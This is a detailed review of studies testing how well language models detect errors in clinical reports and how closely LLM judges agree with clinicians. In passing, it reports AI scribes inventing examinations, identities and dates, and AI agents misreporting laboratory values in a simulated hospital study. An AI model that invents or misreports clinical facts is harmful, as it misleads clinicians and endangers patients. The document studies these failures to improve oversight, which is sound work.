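The rarity of errors explains much less of the difference in PPV between Boston and Kunming, most of which comes from the false-alarm rate. The single prompt wrongly flagged about 18% of the error-free reports in Boston, while Qwen3 flagged about 0.5% in Kunming. At least 1.4% of the Boston reports had an error by the researchers' definition, compared with 4.6% in Kunming. If errors had been as common in Boston as in Kunming, the single prompt's PPV would have risen only from 6% to about 19%, assuming the same detection and false-alarm rates. Qwen3's PPV would still have been a little over 70% if only 1.4% of its reports had an error.

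Part of that gap arises because the studies defined errors differently. In Kunming, typing errors and misnumbered lists counted as errors. In the Boston study of 1,000 reports, the reviewers treated flagged typing errors as false alarms, along with any suspected error that only the images could confirm. One flag concerned a header that read "chest removal" where the main text had "chest tube removal". The Kunming reviewers might well have accepted this flag, since the header does contain a slip, but in Boston it counted as a false alarm. The Boston researchers acknowledge that their strict rule makes the PPV a minimum. A broader definition raises the PPV because more flags count as correct and more reports count as faulty to begin with. It can also greatly change the number of errors counted, as in Pan and colleagues' study, where 1,000 reports contained 506 errors and RadCLARE found 437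 of them.

The models' input text also differed. Wang and colleagues had removed the patients' details and kept mainly the findings and impression. The Boston reports still had headers, addenda and page breaks, a common cause of false alarms according to the researchers. But when the researchers used an extractor to remove most of this material, the PPV rose only from 6.3% to 7.9%, so formatting can't be the main reason.

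The choice of model probably also mattered. Replacing o3 with o4-mini halved the PPV of the three-pass system, and Qwen3 could differ from o3 by as much. The two studies had no model in common, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the model from those of language, writing style and the reviewers' standards.

The number of flags per 1,000 reports gives a better idea of what each system would mean for a radiologist:

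| System | Flags per 1,000 reports | Real errors among them | Did anyone read the unflagged reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Boston (*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*) | 191 | 12 | No |
| Three passes, Boston (same study) | 88 | 14 | No |
| Two models, New York (Sun and colleagues) | 11 | 5 to 9 | No |
| GPT-4o with rules, Taiwan (Weng and colleagues) | 13 | 9 | Yes |
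| Qwen3, Kunming (Wang and colleagues) | 51 | 46 | Yes |

The New York figures assume that the 200 reviewed reports were typical of all 606. A radiologist would need only a few minutes to check the 11 flags per 1,000 reports, but nobody knows how many errors the two models missed. The Taiwanese system would need about as little checking and missed 2 of 18 errors, though it looks for only one kind. Qwen3 has the best overall result, but in Guangzhou, where DeepSeek-R1 also checked everyday Chinese reports for several kinds of error, the PPV was 56.5%. The 90% in Kunming may therefore depend a good deal on the model, reports or reviewers there. Before relying on Qwen3, another hospital would need to have clinicians read a sample of its own flagged and unflagged reports.

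## Do model verdicts match those of clinicians?

A model that sorts reports into accept, revise and reject can give the same verdict as clinicians most of the time and still pass many of the reports that needed work. In this invented example, clinicians and a model review the same 200 reports:

| Clinicians' verdict | Model: accept | Model: revise | Model: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 140 | 9 | 1 | 150 |
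| Revise | 16 | 22 | 2 | 40 |
| Reject | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 159 | 35 | 6 | 200 |

The verdicts match on 140 + 22 + 3 = 165 reports, or 82.5%. Some of these matches are luck, because both sides accept most reports. If the model had handed out its 159 acceptances, 35 revisions and 6 rejections at random, it would still have matched the clinicians on about 63.3% of the reports. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the model covers:

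kappa = (82.5 − 63.3) / (100 − 63.3) = 0.52

The clinicians wanted changes to 50 reports, and the model accepted 19 of them, including three that the clinicians had rejected. This is a false acceptance rate of 38%, which the 82.5% agreement rate does not show. A program that accepted every report would agree with the clinicians 75% of the time but catch none of the 50.

Many medical studies replace kappa with Gwet's coefficient (AC1) because kappa can be very low when one verdict dominates. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. For this table, its estimate is 18%, compared with 63% for kappa, which gives an AC1 of 0.79. On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.52 is "moderate" agreement and an AC1 of 0.79 is "substantial", although both describe the same 200 verdicts, including 19 false acceptances.

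### The nearest real tests

Few studies seem to have used a model to give exactly these three verdicts on finished clinical reports. The closest table of real results is in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), which covers answers to simulated patients' questions about radiology reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer 1 if it contained a clinically significant error, 2 if it was ambiguous or incomplete, and 3 if it was accurate and complete. Three radiologists independently scored 1,200 of the answers, and a panel of four then settled the final scores.

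Gemini agreed with the panel on 90.5% of the answers. But the panel gave full marks to 1,166 of the 1,200, so a judge that always gave full marks would have agreed on 97.2%. Gemini gave full marks to 12 of the 34 deficient answers, or 35%, which is close to the rate in the invented example. These 12 included two of the five answers with a clinically significant error. The paper reports a "critical miss rate" of 0.17% by dividing these two by all 1,200 answers. Gemini also marked down 99 good answers, so only 22 of its 121 low scores were justified. Kappa and AC1, calculated from the published table, are 0.23 and 0.90.

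The panel read Gemini's scores and reasons before it decided, which could have pulled the final scores towards Gemini's. The effect on overall agreement was probably small, since Gemini had already agreed with the individual radiologists on 89% to 90% of the answers. Gemini's reasons sometimes helped. In one answer, a patient with four broken ribs and a dislocated hip was told there were "no serious fractures". Two of the three radiologists had given that answer full marks, and all three lowered their score to 1 after reading Gemini's explanation.

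In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) used four grades of risk, which mean that expert review is unnecessary, optional or required, or that an expert must rewrite the text. Twelve physicians graded 840 texts that models had written from a source, such as an impression based on a report's findings. The researchers had asked for errors of varying severity in about three-quarters of the texts. Ten models then graded the same texts with the source provided.

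Without extra training, no model had an average F1 above 0.55 on the four grades. The models did better when the researchers merged the grades into "safe" (the lower two) and "unsafe" (the upper two). GPT-4o passed 86.1% of the safe texts and caught 83.5% of the unsafe ones, so it wrongly accepted about one in six texts that physicians wanted reviewed or rewritten.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o on synthetic examples. Its F1 for the four grades rose from 0.545 to 0.587, but it now caught only 79.2% of the unsafe texts, while passing 90.6% of the safe ones. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid accepting unsafe texts would do better with the untrained version.

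Some of the missed errors were plain contradictions. In one chest X-ray report, the findings ruled out any sign of pneumonia, but the model-written impression read "Suggestive of pneumonia". The physician gave it the highest risk grade, while an untrained model graded it as low risk.

Aali and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the 90 texts that several physicians had graded, and conclude that it is no worse than a single physician, within a margin of five points of F1. The single physician's own grade counted towards the majority verdict used as the right answer, and this favoured the physician. But F1 gives no extra weight to passing a dangerous text, so the result doesn't rule out that GPT-4o passes more dangerous texts than a physician would.

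Comparing acceptance rates is even less informative about individual reports. In *MRI2Rep*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes reports from liver MRI scans. Claude 3.5 accepted 61.8% of its reports, a junior radiologist 75% and a senior one 70%. The researchers conclude that Claude applies a stricter standard and is a reliable judge. However, the radiologists saw only 40 of the system's reports, so the difference could be due to chance. They also worked from the images, while Claude compared each report with the original radiologist's report. Most importantly, the study does not compare verdicts on the same report. A judge that accepts 62% of the 40 reports could still accept all ten that the junior radiologist rejected.

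In *RadJEPA* (2026), two people and three models scored the same 500 chest X-ray reports from 0 to 5, with scores of 4 or more counting as acceptable. Kappa for all five raters together was 0.71, but this includes agreement between models, which accounts for three of the ten possible pairs of raters. The models' majority score was within one point of the human score in 94.2% of cases, though a one-point difference can change whether a report counts as acceptable.

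Atsukawa, Tatekawa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Radiology Residents’ Reporting Skills Using Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise what a senior radiologist changed in a report. Two radiologists and GPT-4o compared 100 drafts by residents with the final versions and noted which of six kinds of change each contained. GPT-4o agreed fairly well with the radiologists on added findings, deleted findings and new recommendations, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.74. Kappa was only 0.29 to 0.43 for added negative findings, corrected wording and corrected diagnoses, the last of which probably matter most to the patient. The two radiologists agreed with each other at 0.84 or better on all six. However, their software highlighted the changes in colour, which gave them an advantage, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

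### How far clinicians agree with each other

A model is unlikely to agree with a clinician more often than a second clinician would. Agreement between clinicians is therefore the usual benchmark, although it varies widely.

Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, had 31 clinicians from Flemish hospitals and general practices assess 30 summaries of Dutch discharge letters. For each summary they answered 61 questions about layout and 33 about content, and gave an overall rating from "very bad" to "very good". Kappa between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.07 to 0.56, with a median of 0.36. On content alone, with missing, irrelevant and invented information treated as separate categories, kappa for the whole group was 0.22. Agreement was lowest on medication, partly because clinicians interpreted the instruction to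 "show temporary medication" differently.

Yet the same study reports an intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, of 0.945. Deschepper and colleagues explain the gap mainly by the layout questions, which nearly everyone answered with "yes". Such lopsided answers can lower kappa while the correlation stays high. The number of raters offers a simpler explanation. If the reliability of one rater is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

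k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.36 and k = 31, this gives 0.946, almost exactly the published 0.945. The published figure is therefore probably the reliability of the average rating from 31 clinicians, whereas a hospital report usually has one reviewer. If the same holds for the overall rating, its published value of 0.776 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.10 for a single clinician.

Clinicians agree with each other more on narrower questions. In the study by Aali and colleagues, agreement on the four risk grades (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is again perfect) was 0.86 for impressions written from findings and 0.94 for Spanish translations. It was 0.56 for one-line summaries of patients' questions, where it is less clear what a good summary must contain. The two senior radiologists in Kunming, who looked for defined classes of error, had a kappa of 0.78.

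Studies also need to define the border between "accept" and "revise". Diao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, had specialist nurses review 188 texts that a small Qwen model had written for patients with bladder cancer. The nurses could choose no edit, a minor edit, a major edit, or withholding and rewriting the text. Only 3.7% needed no edit, and 31.4% needed a major edit or had to be withheld. The acceptance rate is 3.7% if a minor edit counts as a revision and 68.6% if it doesn't. Pairs of nurses initially agreed on 78.9% of the 152 texts in the main part of the study. A model could agree with nurses as often as they agreed with each other and still make worse mistakes, for instance if the nurses differed mostly over minor edits and the model passed texts that they would have withheld.

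### An audit of six judges in Germany

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, November 2026) makes a broad comparison of LLM judges with clinicians. It uses four sets of German texts based on routine records from a university hospital. In earlier studies, clinicians had independently assessed all the texts by scoring a text, choosing between two texts, or deciding whether a passage has an error.

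| Texts | Task | Agreement between clinicians | Agreement of judges with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven qualities from 1 to 5 | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Score eight qualities from 1 to 5 and look for stigmatising language | 0.80 for the scores | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a doctor and one by a model | Compare the two on five criteria | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
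| 710 sections of letters explaining results to cancer patients | Mark major and critical errors | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |

The agreement figures are Gwet's coefficients. Models had written all the texts except the doctors' discharge summaries.

The six judges were open models: three versions of Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Mistral's Magistral Small and Google's MedGemma. The researchers tried each with a plain prompt, with the detailed rules used to train the clinicians, and with example judgements. They also combined the verdicts of three models by vote. They ran every judgement three times.

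No combination of model and prompt was reliable in all three formats. Example judgements helped every model choose between two texts, but made one of the Qwen models much worse at finding errors. The detailed rules made all the models' scores less accurate, perhaps because the models already understood words like "thorough" well enough and applied the rules' definitions badly. Voting brought no clear benefit, and reasoning before answering didn't help consistently. With the rules in the prompt, the Qwen model that reasons found 62% of the major and critical errors, while its counterpart that answers directly found 90%.

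Pakull and colleagues then asked what would change if a hospital replaced its clinicians with a judge. For each format they chose a judge that had done well in the comparison:

| Format | Judge | Result of replacing the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 57.2% of ratings changed |
| Choosing between two texts | gpt-oss-120b with examples | 41.7% of winners changed |
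| Finding errors | Qwen3-235B with rules | 10% of major or critical errors missed |

The 57.2% may overstate the disagreement, since it counts even a move from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale. Individual clinicians also differed from their panel by about half a point on average on the report summaries, so some of their ratings would have changed category too. But the judge's deviations mostly went in one direction on each criterion. It overrated the accuracy of the report summaries by 0.66 points on average and their brevity by 1.31 points, and it underrated their thoroughness by 0.48. Averaging many ratings would not remove this bias, and overrating accuracy is the kind of error that leads to false acceptance.

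Finding errors is the format closest to the checks that hospitals want. The 10% miss rate, which could plausibly be between 5% and 18%, belongs to the most sensitive combination. The least sensitive, MedGemma with the detailed rules, missed 87%. The high sensitivity came with many false alarms. The chosen judge had the lowest agreement with the oncologists of any combination, an AC1 of 0.52. For a yes/no verdict, this means that the judge and the oncologists differed on at least 24% of the sections, and missed errors can explain only a small part of this. The judges' verdicts also changed between runs on 6.5% to 10.3% of the sections, depending on the model.

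The paper stresses that the judges diverged most from the clinicians where the clinicians were unanimous, but this result depends on the paper's measure. The measure compares the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of the clinicians', so it penalises any deviation more heavily when all the clinicians chose the same rating. By average distance from the clinicians' median, the judges did slightly better on texts on which the clinicians agreed more.

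The audit covers one hospital, and the comparison of discharge summaries uses only 35 pairs. All six judges are open models released in 2025, so stronger models might do better.

### Judges' preference for model-written text

Clinicians and the chosen judge model differed most clearly on the pairs of discharge summaries. Clinicians preferred the doctor's summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, and called the rest a tie. The judge picked the doctor's summary in 66.3% and the model's in 33.7%. A rule that always picked the doctor's summary would have matched the clinicians far more often than the judge did.

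A judge picking at random would choose the model's text half the time, so the 33.7% could mean that gpt-oss-120b often failed to detect what the clinicians disliked. Some other judges chose the model's text more often than the doctor's. MedGemma matched the clinicians in 54% of comparisons when the doctor's summary came first and in 30% when it came second. Since the clinicians nearly always preferred the doctor's summary, MedGemma must have chosen the model's in more than half of the comparisons overall.

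These figures also show a bias towards whichever text comes first. All six judges matched the clinicians less often when the doctor's summary came second, and 17% to 34% of verdicts, depending on the model, changed when the order was reversed. Most of these changes were towards the model's text, but a judge that favours the first text would also switch to the model's summary once it moved into first place. The overall shares combine both orders, so they are better evidence of a preference for model-written text than the direction of the changes, which Pakull and colleagues also cite.

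Pakull and colleagues suspect that models favour features typical of model-written text, rather than their own writing in particular. One of the Qwen judges had written the summaries, but other judges switched to its text more often than it did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge may overlook errors typical of its own model family, because models in a family learn from similar data and have similar gaps. They also cite studies in which judges rewarded fluent language despite factual mistakes.

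Clinicians show the opposite preference in radiology too. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, five medical professionals assessed 104 lumbar spine MRI reports written by radiologists and 21 written by ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which were which. The radiologists' reports had higher median scores for every quality. The two radiologists in the liver study accepted 95% and 100% of the original reports, compared with 75% and 70% of the system's.

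The bias matters most to a hospital if the same model reviews both doctors' reports and other models' drafts. That model could send back a clumsy but correct report and pass a fluent draft with an error. The German audit did not test this directly, since its judges compared two texts for the same patient instead of judging each one separately.

### Why other studies find close agreement

Several studies of English texts found that models agree with clinicians at least as well as clinicians agree with each other. Pakull and colleagues cite three. In one, a model judge's scores for summaries of patient records had an agreement of 0.818 with human scores and a median difference of zero. In MedHELM, a large set of medical tests, a jury of models reached an agreement of 0.47 with clinicians, above the agreement between clinicians. In the third, a system that checks individual statements against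 the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, compared with 88.5% for the best-matched pair of clinicians. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) reports a similar result in radiology, where the error counts of GREEN, a model that assesses radiology reports, correlate with experts' counts at 0.63, and the experts' own average correlations range from 0.48 to 0.64.

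These results and the German ones can both be right. On the nursing summaries, some of the German judges also agreed with the clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with each other, with coefficients of up to 0.86 against 0.80. The coefficient for such scores gives partial credit for near misses, and on a five-point scale a rating one step off gets 94% of the credit. A judge can therefore change more than half of the ratings and keep a high coefficient. Pooling seven or eight qualities into one figure also lets easy ones, such as comprehensibility, make up for hard ones, such as accuracy.

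Similar average scores are even weaker evidence that a model and clinicians agree on individual reports. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, clinicians gave 60 echocardiography reports for patients an average of 18.15 points out of 20, and a model gave them 18.28. The averages could be just as close if clinicians and the model had marked down entirely different reports.

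The tasks differ as well. Deciding whether a record supports one statement is easier than weighing up a whole text. Li, Li and colleagues found the same pattern across their review, in which agreement tended to be higher for well-defined tasks with explicit criteria than for open-ended ones:

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of identical verdicts | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
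| Kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The medians come from different studies with different tasks, so they don't show that a typical judge has all three. Each row includes only a small part of the 134 studies. Judges in this field mostly assess text written by other models, so the figures are only indirect evidence about checking doctors' reports. They also don't show how a judge responds when someone removes or alters a fact in the text.

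Agreement can depend heavily on whether a person or a model wrote the text. The system with 93.2% agreement reached only 67% on summaries written by people, and the clinicians' agreement with each other fell to a similar level. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with automatic labels matching a radiologist's for 96% of findings taken from reports but only 81% of statements by models.

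Researchers have to decide whose verdict counts as correct. Li, Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. When several experts often disagree, a judge can easily match one of them. If a hospital counted a model's acceptance as correct whenever any one clinician would have accepted the report, it would leave many false acceptances out of its statistics, even though the reports were no better.

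## What model reviewers fail to notice

Controlled tests are well suited to finding exactly what a model reviewer overlooks. Researchers change one thing in a text and give the model both versions separately. If the verdict stays the same, the model has missed the change. A comparison with clinicians, such as the German audit by Pakull and colleagues, is less precise because real texts often have several faults at once.

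A common measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the model gives the faulty version of a text a worse score than the correct one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, while guessing or flagging every text scores 0.5.

### Missing facts in consultation notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to sign. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM judge given both the transcript and the note can tell when the note is missing something.

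The researchers needed notes in which a known fact was certainly missing. Public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, but all 98 notes they checked differed materially from the matching transcripts, in 7 to 11 places on average. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Other models checked the list, and the researchers used it to repair the clinician's note. The extraction method recovered 646 of 650 known facts when they tested it on consultations they had written themselves.

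They then made a faulty copy of the repaired notes for each of 500 pairs. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered one in the other 202. Two models used written rules to grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the lower grade counted if they disagreed. The rules were necessary because, without them, two models agreed poorly on the importance of the same details, with a kappa of only 0.18.

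Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts in the notes appeared more than once. The researchers therefore recorded how much of each fact was left. Of the 293 omission pairs in the final test, 150 had no trace of the fact, 86 had a fragment, and 57 still had a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

The eight judge designs all used the same GPT model and covered every combination of three choices. In every design the judge checked whether the transcript supported the note, and in half it also checked whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times with the results combined.

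Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The four designs with an explicit question about missing information scored 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, little better than the others.

A hospital would have only one version of each note, which makes the task harder. The two designs with a yes/no question about missing information flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

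These results depend partly on the model and its settings. The judges had to answer without reasoning first. When one of them could reason at length, its discrimination on a subset of the omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model with the same prompt detected about 20% of the omissions, with false alarms in 1% to 4% of the complete notes. It too was much better at judging added or altered content, with a discrimination of 0.96 compared with 0.68 for omissions.

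Fox and colleagues explain the gap by noting that the judge can compare an invented sentence with the transcript, whereas a missing fact leaves no text in the note to compare. They draw on AbsenceBench, a test from outside medicine, whose developers suggest that a model's attention (the mechanism that relates one piece of text to another) cannot easily focus on missing text. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the missing fact is still in the transcript. Much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, so the judge also has to decide which statements should be there.

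Doctors may not have the same weakness. In a study by Biro and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors and about the same share of the omissions. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

### Checking fact by fact

If the explanation is right, a judge should do better when it has specific facts to look for. Instead of "Is anything missing?", the question becomes "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The researchers built a pipeline that works this way:

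1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names that fact.

On a subset of the pairs, flagging a note for any missing critical fact detected 20.6% of the omissions, while setting a threshold on the share of facts covered detected 7.6% with the same number of false alarms. One missing fact among 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

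The second method needs only one call to a model. Using a prompt written by an automatic optimiser, the judge lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. This worked only after the researchers let the model reason. They flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10.

| Method | Omissions detected | Critical omissions detected | False alarms on complete notes | Cost per note | Content of a flag |
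|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact |
| Single call | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 | A score |

The detection figures for the single call come from a majority vote over three runs. Individual runs detected slightly more omissions than the vote did (39% to 41%) and falsely flagged 6% to 10% of the complete notes. If one note in ten had an omission, about half of the pipeline's flags and 40% of the single call's would be correct. Both methods would miss most of the incomplete notes.

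Most of the improvement seems to come from judging each fact separately. Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but asking for one overall score raised discrimination only from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a verdict on each fact in a similar list, reached 0.79 on the same pairs.

Both methods fail when a fact missing from one place still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes and the single call flagged four. In one such note, the examination section had lost an important finding but the impression still referred to it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs that the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a doctor in a hurry might not look. Anyone who reads the whole note can find the information, so it is debatable whether this is an omission. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section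 separately but have not tested this.

The pipeline is also worse than ordinary judges on pairs with added or altered content. Its discrimination was only 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single call. An invented sentence does not remove any of the listed facts, so the pipeline would need a second judge to look for unsupported statements.

Fox and colleagues, who did the study at Composo, build AI evaluation tools commercially and designed the pipeline themselves, so they stand to gain if ordinary judges fail and fact-by-fact checking works. They have published the test pairs, prompts and verdicts, and they report that Composo's own production judge scored a poor 0.52 on omissions. The researchers selected ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge, and a physician sided with the pipeline in all ten. The physician did not know which system had given which verdict, but was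 a co-author of the study. No outside clinician has confirmed that the removed facts needed to be in the notes.

### Notes from three commercial scribes

In a companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same team counted errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribe products wrote from 142 recorded, simulated or invented consultations. A model searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements, which left 618.

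By this count, 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed failure. Two of the scribes added physical examinations to notes of telephone consultations. The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded, since a scribe connected to the patient's record would often have had the real ones.

Clinicians confirmed 32 of the 33 failures they checked. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine failures, although the researchers had drawn these from the more important rejections. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 31.3%, but how much higher depends on the standard. On a fifth of the notes, the researchers changed only the reviewing model's instruction, from strict to lenient. The share of candidate errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of these notes had a confirmed failure, depending on the standard.

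Omissions made up only 23.1% of the confirmed failures, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by people. One possible reason is that the census relied on models, which may have missed omissions here too. The reviewing models confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Some of the rejections were surely correct, since a good note leaves many details out, but Fox and colleagues also think the census probably undercounts omissions.

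The researchers then tried both fact-by-fact methods on 261 of these notes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed failure. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the census had missed. With a stricter threshold, set on the real notes, the single call detected 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. So a hospital would have to set the threshold on its own notes, and would need clinicians to decide which of them are complete.

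### Why omissions in radiology reports look easy

These results seem to conflict with those from Kunming, where Qwen3 found 96% of the omissions. But Wang and colleagues counted an omission only if the missing item appeared in the other half of the same report, so the model only had to check which of the findings the impression mentioned. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the omissions in the Wenzhou test by Zhou and colleagues, where the omissions were also detectable from the report text alone.

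A second mention of a fact thus helped the model in Kunming but led the judges of the scribe notes to miss errors. A radiology checker compares two parts that are supposed to match, while the scribe judges looked for the fact anywhere in the note. This supports the suggestion to check notes section by section, at least where it is clear which facts belong in which section.

### Errors outside the checklist

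Judges can also miss false statements that are plainly in the text if nobody has told them what to check. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in a model's answers to medical questions. Another model marked the original and altered answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. In 80% of their assessments, clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that the planted error could change diagnosis or treatment.

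On all three sets of questions, the most common result was no change in score. Paired discrimination was 0.60 on HealthBench, a widely used set from OpenAI, and close to chance on its version for professional users. The rubrics were especially poor at detecting wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds, which were among the errors clinicians most agreed were serious. For example, if a criterion requires only that the answer recommend paracetamol, an answer with a hundred times the right dose can satisfy it.

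Criteria that name a specific fact worked better. In a separate test on especially difficult errors, removing such criteria lowered discrimination from 0.79 to 0.66. But nobody can list every possible error in advance, so the researchers also tried splitting answers into single claims and checking each against search results. Among 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this method flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, though some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the original answers.

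The study concerns answers to questions, but a hospital's checklist for reports could fail in the same way. A checklist that covers sides, units and contradictions would not help a model detect an unsuitable recommendation.

### What a judge gains from the patient's record

The scribe judges had the transcript, whereas a checker of hospital reports often has only the report. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how much access to the source matters. The study used records of AI agents looking up test results and ordering drugs or tests in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The eight types of error included the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory check and a misreported value.

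Six open models judged the records with different amounts of information. The score here is the share of faulty records flagged minus the share of their correct originals flagged, so 0 means no discrimination and 1 is perfect. These are the results when the judges had to check each step:

| What the judge saw | Errors that left the agent's answer unchanged | Errors that changed the answer | Correct records flagged |
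|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the responses from the patient record | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judges the responses from the patient record raised the score by 0.39 across all errors. It also greatly reduced false alarms, probably because the judges could confirm that a correct action was justified. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no further benefit and made misreported values harder to detect.

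Misreported values were the hardest type of error to catch even with all the information, with a score of 0.45. In a typical case, the record gives one laboratory result and the agent reports another. A majority of the six judges flagged only 35% of these errors. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed faulty records as safe. In nine of the explanations, the judge acknowledged that the value contradicted the record but did not treat this as a reason to flag anything, which a clearer instruction might correct.

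Medical training did not help MedGemma detect tenfold overdoses. It missed four of the nine, while the other five judges, including the general model of the same size, caught all nine.

Ghafouri also tested a rule-based program that could consult the full patient record. It detected 71% of the errors alone, and a majority vote of the judges detected 87%. Together they detected 97%, because they missed different errors. The program found every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong drug or test codes, whereas the judges found all of the wrong codes. The published rates imply that the errors both missed were all misreported values, and that both missed about one in five errors of that type.

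The 97% does not account for false alarms. Correct records entered the study only if they had passed the rule-based program, so the program could not raise a false alarm on them, though it probably would in ordinary use. Even the strongest single judge would have a PPV of only 25% if 1% of records had an error, and 63% if 5% did.

The judges that saw only the final answer were like a text-only checker faced with a source error, so that result applies directly to reports. The size of the gain from seeing the record is less likely to carry over, because the agents' tasks were short and the simulated record held exact values and codes to compare. The main source of a radiology report is an image, which a text-only model cannot read. Doctors' orders, earlier reports and laboratory results could still reveal some errors, as the orders did in Taiwan. Access to the source is not enough, since the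 scribe judges had the whole transcript and still missed most omissions. Combining rules with a model has better support, because it also worked well on everyday reports in Taiwan, though only for laterality errors.

### Training judges with planted errors

In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to teach small models the difference between a serious error and a harmless change of wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 4,000 altered chest X-ray reports, half with a clinically significant error and half with a harmless change. A clinician checked 400 of them and approved 93%.

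The test consisted of 200 pairs of reports with a significant difference and 200 with a harmless one:

| Judge | Significant errors detected | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 78.5% | 70.5% |
| MedGemma-4B before training | 49.0% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma-4B after training | 75.5% | 80.0% |

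The Qwen model first listed the differences and then graded them, while the others did both at once. Before training, it treated nearly every difference as serious. Training corrected much of this, but the model then missed about one significant error in five, up from one in twenty. After training, MedGemma overrated fewer differences and also missed fewer significant errors.

These judges compared each altered report with a correct one, which a hospital checker doesn't have. The training data also closely resembled the test. Claude wrote the instructions for planting errors after analysing the test examples, although the researchers told it not to copy them.

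Models can still miss omissions when they have a correct report for comparison. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) planted one to three errors in reports on several kinds of scan and asked models to count them. The models found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings when there was more than one.

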